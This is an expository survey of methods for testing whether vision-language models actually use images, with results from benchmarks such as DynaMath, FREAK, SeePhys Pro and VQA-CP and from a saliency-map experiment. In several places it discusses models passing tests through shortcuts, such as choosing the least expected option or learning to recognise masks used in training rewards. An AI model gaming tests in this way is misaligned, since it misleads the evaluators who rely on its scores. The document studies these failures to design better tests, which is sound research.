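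Even when models got the edited picture wrong, they had usually reacted to the edit. On average, the edit lowered the probability of the ordinary answer by 11% and raised the probability of the correct answer more than that of the other wrong options. This reaction would register as sensitivity under a KL divergence. It was in the right direction but too small to change the answer.

A model could do well on FREAK's main score without looking at the pictures by always choosing the least expected option. Testing the model on the original pictures too would expose this strategy.

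### Pairs and sets of ten

*DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses 501 short programs, each of which generates variants of one math problem. A problem counts as solved only if the model gets all ten tested versions right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, answered 64.8% of the individual questions correctly but solved only 35.3% of the problems.

Random errors also lower this score. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each version correctly would get every version right on only 35% of the problems. But randomness explains little of the gap, because four leading models repeated their first answer 92% to 99% of the time when Zou and colleagues asked them the same questions again. GPT-4o, for example, kept placing the corner of the graph of |x − a| at zero after the corner had moved.

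A model can use the picture and still get the answer wrong. Claude sometimes gave the same answer whatever the picture showed, such as a period of 2π for every sine wave, but this accounted for only 4.1% of the problems it got wrong. Misreading figures caused 33.1% of its errors, and miscalculation caused 18.9%. So getting all ten versions right is much stronger evidence about grounding than getting one wrong, although 31 of the programs change only the text and don't test whether the model responds to changes in the picture.

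In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye and colleagues applied the same all-or-nothing rule to pairs of pictures with different right answers. A model that always gives the same answer to a question therefore has a pair accuracy of zero.

The pairs revealed a loss that an ordinary benchmark did not show. In two runs, Ye and colleagues trained a 3B model for 400 steps on geometry problems with real diagrams. Accuracy on new geometry problems rose from 17.5% to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in the other. But pair accuracy on a separate task, finding a named point in a plot and reading its coordinate, fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. Training on geometry problems does not always cause this loss. In a different run, a 7B model gained 3.5 points on the same pairs.

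### Removing the image

The share of accuracy that survives without the image shows how much a benchmark depends on it, once lucky guesses are taken out. To do this, Ye and colleagues subtract the accuracy expected from chance, c:

share kept = (accuracy without the image − c) / (accuracy with the image − c)

Without images, an untrained 3B model kept 83% of its raw accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. After the correction, it kept 27% on BLINK and 66% on MathVerse. The two benchmarks looked equally easy to answer without images when measured by raw accuracy, but BLINK depends on images much more.

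The same correction reduces the figures from *Mirage*. On a set of medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with the images and 43.9% without them, so it kept 67% of its raw accuracy. Subtracting the 20% expected by chance from both scores lowers this to 52%, which is still a lot for questions meant to test whether a model can read medical images.

A test that tells a model the image is missing and asks it to guess can underestimate how many questions the model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks under these instructions than when they left the image out without comment.

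One proposal is to discard every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks and changed the ranking of models on two of them. On questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

GPT-5.1 may still have got some information from the images despite this low score. The filter keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 answered wrongly without the images, so a model that ignored images and always repeated its answers would score zero. The filter also discards questions that a model could answer either by reading the image or by guessing.

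### Benchmark gains from training without images

Removing images during training tests whether a model improved by learning to read them. *Same Reward, Different Skills* showed that models trained on gray canvases instead of images can make much of the usual gain on geometry problems. The table shows the gain in percentage points for a 3B model that started at 17.5%, tested with real diagrams.

| What accompanied each training question | Gain |
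|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 |
| Text derived from the diagram | 17.1 |
| Nothing | 13.7 |
| Gray canvas | 12.5 |

When Ye and colleagues removed the diagrams at test time, none of these models gained more than 5 points over the untrained model. Even the models trained without diagrams needed them at test time to show most of their improvement. A removal test alone would therefore wrongly suggest that these models had learned from images.

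In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on physics questions. Reinforcement learning with every training image masked still raised accuracy on tests with visible images. Further controls, including deleting text from the questions, suggest that the model learned from the wording and from regularities in the dataset.

*Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang et al., 2026) reports that removing or blanking the images made little difference with GRPO and raised DAPO's score on MathVista by 3.5%. The DAPO result may reflect a weak baseline, because the 7B DAPO model with images averaged 55.8% on six general benchmarks, compared with 62.0% for GRPO.

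These results undermine claims that a model uses images better if it scores higher on a benchmark than it did before training. They affect the headline gains of VPPO and PGPO, which are both measured against the untrained model. They matter less when researchers compare a sensitivity reward with a correctness reward on the same data, because training with either reward can produce the gains that don't require images.

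The share of a gain that comes from better perception also depends on the starting model. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compares accuracy on diagrams with accuracy on text descriptions containing the same information. After strong training on text reasoning, reinforcement learning with images mainly improved perception. Without that earlier training, it modestly improved accuracy on both diagrams and text.

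### Changing what should not matter

A grounded model should give the same answer when a change to the input leaves the relevant facts intact. Xiang and colleagues prepared 1,000 physics problems, each in four forms with the same answer. The first form is entirely text. The second moves the structure of the system, such as the layout of a circuit, into a diagram. The third adds the labels and quantities to the diagram, and the fourth puts everything, including a handwritten question, into one image.

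| Who answered | Text only (%) | Everything in one image (%) | Correct in all four forms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.0 | 46.5 | 33.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0 | 66.5 | 47.0 |
| High-school students | 54.0 | 56.0 | 49.0 |

The students were the least accurate on the text problems but the most consistent. The students, like Claude and Gemini, answered a subset of 200 problems. Averaged over all the models, the largest drop from one form to the next was 7.4 points, when the labels and quantities moved into the diagram.

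A drop in performance doesn't prove that a model answers from habit, since the model may be worse at reading diagrams or handwriting. Consistency alone doesn't prove grounding either, because a model that answers "yes" to everything is consistent. Requiring correct answers in all four forms rules out that strategy.

### Can a saliency map serve as the judge?

A saliency map might seem to offer a quicker check of what a model used. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark:

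1. Train one group of classifiers with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so that it helps to predict the answer.
2. Train a second group with the watermark on half of each, so that it carries no information about the answer.
3. Train a third group without watermarks.
4. Give every classifier the same test photographs with and without the watermark, and draw maps with five common methods.

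Accuracy shows which classifiers had learned to rely on the watermark. The table gives the AUC on test images with each arrangement of watermarks.

| Watermarks in training | 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Half of each | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first group did much worse when the watermark stopped being informative, while the second did equally well in every condition. A good map should therefore give the watermark much more importance for the first group. But for both groups, the maps gave the watermarked area about twice the image's average importance when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent.

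Across all three groups, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance assigned to the watermark's area, depending on the method. In a comparison of the first two groups, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which has no access to the classifier, produced similar maps. When Clark and colleagues reversed the number scale so that dark pixels had high values, adding the watermark lowered the area's importance for the first two groups under three of the five methods.

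The maps marked the watermark most strongly for the third group, which had never seen it in training. The maps may be partly accurate, because watermarks lowered that group's AUC from 0.90 to as low as 0.85. The second group may also have used the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the picture. But if a map looks much the same whether a model relies on a shortcut, removes it or just performs worse because of it, we can't use the map to tell whether the model is grounded.

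The experiment used one standard type of image classifier and default settings for the maps, so other classifiers or settings may work better. Maps can still help researchers decide which part of an image to alter in a test of behavior.

### Hard tests that models can pass without grounding

Accuracy on a deliberately difficult test can mislead too, as training on random cues showed with VQA-CPv2. Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* that a model should be able to answer a proper test question correctly only if it relies on the relevant objects and reasons correctly. Such a test should then produce almost no correct answers with bad grounding.

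Researchers examined four tests, including VQA-CPv2, in which the distribution of answers differs from that in training. To measure grounding, they altered the object descriptions given to the model and checked whether its answers relied on the relevant ones. By this measure, 64% to 74% of the UpDn model's correct answers were badly grounded. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because a model can read an object correctly and still give the same answer without it if its prior favors that answer.

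Reich and Schultz then built a test that changes the evidence. They took questions whose answer is an object, such as "cat", and replaced that object in the model's input with up to ten others of the same kind, such as "dog" or "bird". They tested four models trained in the usual way, then retrained them after correcting errors in the relevant object descriptions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

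| Model | Original questions, usual training | Changed evidence, usual training | Original questions, corrected training | Changed evidence, corrected training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 40.1 | 16.3 | 41.7 | 64.4 |
| LXMERT | 42.0 | 13.8 | 42.2 | 58.7 |
| MMN | 43.1 | 21.1 | 43.8 | 59.9 |
| MAC | 40.4 | 15.8 | 40.8 | 63.9 |

The corrected training raised accuracy on the original questions by less than two points, but roughly tripled or quadrupled accuracy on the changed ones. On the original questions alone, the training would have seemed barely effective. Some of the gain may come from familiarity, since both the corrected training and the new test use descriptions edited to match the answer.

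### Why the test needs a measure that training did not optimize

Training can raise a score in unintended ways, so a high score on the measure used for training is poor evidence that the model learned what was intended. Gao and colleagues reward a model for changing its predictions when parts of the image are masked and for keeping them when noise is added. Their 7B models averaged about three points higher on general benchmarks than models trained with GRPO. But the models' responses to masking and noise can no longer serve as independent tests of grounding, because the models may have learned to recognize masks and ignore that type of noise. Changing a number in a diagram would be a fairer test.

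An independent measure can also reveal where a gain came from. In Berger and colleagues' work on attention, for example, a comparison on fixed text showed that training had mainly changed what the model wrote.

Tests with changed evidence need the same care if training uses similar examples. Ye and colleagues trained a 7B model on plots with 8 or 12 points, then tested it on plots with 20 points and on pairs they had built before the training set. The training reward exceeded 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on new plots kept rising through step 75, so the reward was a poor measure of what the model had learned. Accuracy changed by at most 5.3 points on pairs in other formats, such as tables, so the large improvement was specific to coordinate plots.

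The table compares the tests with the four conditions for grounding, assuming that training did not optimize the measure.

| Test | Output depends on the input | It depends on the right part | It follows a changed fact | It ignores irrelevant changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole image | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hide the evidence, then other regions | Yes | Yes, on average | No | Partly |
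| Show one picture that contradicts expectation | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Change one fact and require both answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Require all ten variants | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Present the same problem in several forms | Partly | No | No | Yes, for changes of format |
| Shift which answers are common | No | No | No | No |
| Inspect a saliency map | Not reliably | Not reliably | No | Not reliably |

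A test can cover all four conditions by combining pairs that differ in one relevant fact with pairs that differ only in irrelevant details, provided that the edits leave no other clue to the answer. Ye and colleagues checked for such clues in their 20-point plots by training simple classifiers to tell the two versions apart, which the classifiers could not do.
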